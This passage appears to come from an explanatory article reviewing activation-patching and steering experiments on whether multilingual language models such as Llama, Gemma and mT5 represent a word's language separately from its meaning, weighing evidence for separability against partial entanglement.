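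To change the concept alone, Dumas and colleagues patched the last token of the word to be translated, at a chosen layer and every layer after it. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book", taking the concept from the first prompt and the language from the second. Starting later had no effect, apparently because the last token of the prompt had already collected the information.

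These swaps can test the claim about changing content, which adding a language vector can't do because it changes only the language. They also separate the language a model reads from the language it is about to write, which can't be told apart in the sentences usually used to train language vectors. The first prompt asked about a German word, but the output switched to Italian, so the copied activation must have carried the output language. Each activation also came from an actual run of the model, so the effect is less likely to depend on an activation the model would never produce, although combining two runs is still artificial.

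The swaps alone don't show that concepts have the same representation in every language. The model might store "book" in a different form for each input language and translate each form into Chinese separately. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged a concept's activations over prompts with five different input languages and patched in the average. If the forms were unrelated, the average should have been a useless mixture. Instead, the correct Chinese word became more likely than with a single source prompt. Averaging over five prompts with the same pair of languages did not make it more likely.

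The improvement appeared in all the other models tested, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B. Models could also write definitions from the averaged activations, and these matched reference definitions about as closely as the ones they wrote when prompted normally. But the stage at which only the language changed was less pronounced in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, which suggests that language and concept arrive at layers closer together in those models.

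Averaging is good evidence for a large shared component, but some entanglement between language and content could remain. In the example where French spreads out its content numbers, "dog" has 5 and "chien" has 6. Their average, 5.5, is still much closer to either than to the numbers for "house". The test therefore rules out unrelated codes for each language but would not detect a modest dependence like this one.

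### The case for separability

Researchers have changed content and kept the language in other tasks too. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) copied the last token's activation from an English prompt such as "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt asking for France's official language. In the middle layers of two decoder-only models, XGLM and EuroLLM, this often changed which question the model answered but not the language it answered in, so the expected answer here would be "París". *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) computed a vector for the concept of an antonym from English prompts. Adding this vector in a Spanish context led Llama 3.1 70B to give the Spanish antonym rather than the English one.

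For whole sentences, the best evidence comes from Qian and Scherrer. When they patched in the activation of a different sentence at layer 16, Gemma switched to English and still translated the original sentence. The translations matched the English references as well as when the activation came from the same sentence, so the copied activation evidently carried the language and almost nothing about the sentence. One layer later, the source of the activation began to matter. On a reading test, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17 when the activation came from the same question in another language, but was only 26%, close to chance, when it came from a different question.

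The results for Qwen 3.5 9B were similar. In Llama 3.1 8B, the right sentence already had a small advantage at the layer where the language switched, but this advantage accounted for less than 2% of the effect.

Lasnier and colleagues identified their two groups of attention heads by corrupting the example translations in a prompt. They either translated the examples into a mixture of languages, which preserved their meaning but hid the target language, or replaced them with random sentences in the target language, which removed the correct meaning. The heads that best repaired one kind of damage were mostly different from those that best repaired the other. Switching off the language heads made the model translate into the wrong language.

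### The case for partial entanglement

The two groups of heads also overlap somewhat. The index that Lasnier and colleagues report for the top 5% of heads in each group implies that about 23% of one group also belonged to the other, compared with about 5% for two random selections of that size. Some heads may therefore help with both tasks, although a shared head could still write language and meaning along different directions.

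The cleanest separation of language from content in whole sentences also depends on English being the target language. When Qian and Scherrer tried to switch to other languages, the language mostly changed at layers 22 to 24, after the content had arrived, and it changed in at most 44% of outputs for pairs with different scripts. They interpret the early switch to English as a default, so it may not show how the model chooses among languages in general.

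Models don't seem to represent a concept in exactly the same way in every language. Schut and colleagues' topic vectors differed somewhat between languages, and the language vector behind the Finnish answer about printer ink also carried a topic. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared 40 small models, matched except for their training languages and random starting points. The language a model learned alongside English affected where English concepts lay relative to one another, even after the researchers aligned the models' representations. This shows that languages influence each other during training, but it doesn't rule out changing language and content separately in a finished model.

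Architecture may also matter. In mT5, which processes the input with one stack of layers and generates the output with another, information about the question and the output language reached the last token at about the same depth. Swaps that changed only one of them rarely worked. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* leaves open whether the two are entangled in mT5 or just reach the last token at a similar depth.

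Most of the experiments that favour separability use very different contents, such as a book and a lemon, or a capital city and an official language. A model in which language and content are mildly entangled would pass them, just as the two-number model does until "wolf" is added to its vocabulary. Swapping near-synonyms would be a harder test, and so would using words without a direct equivalent, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Dumas and colleagues mention that they did not study concepts of this last kind.
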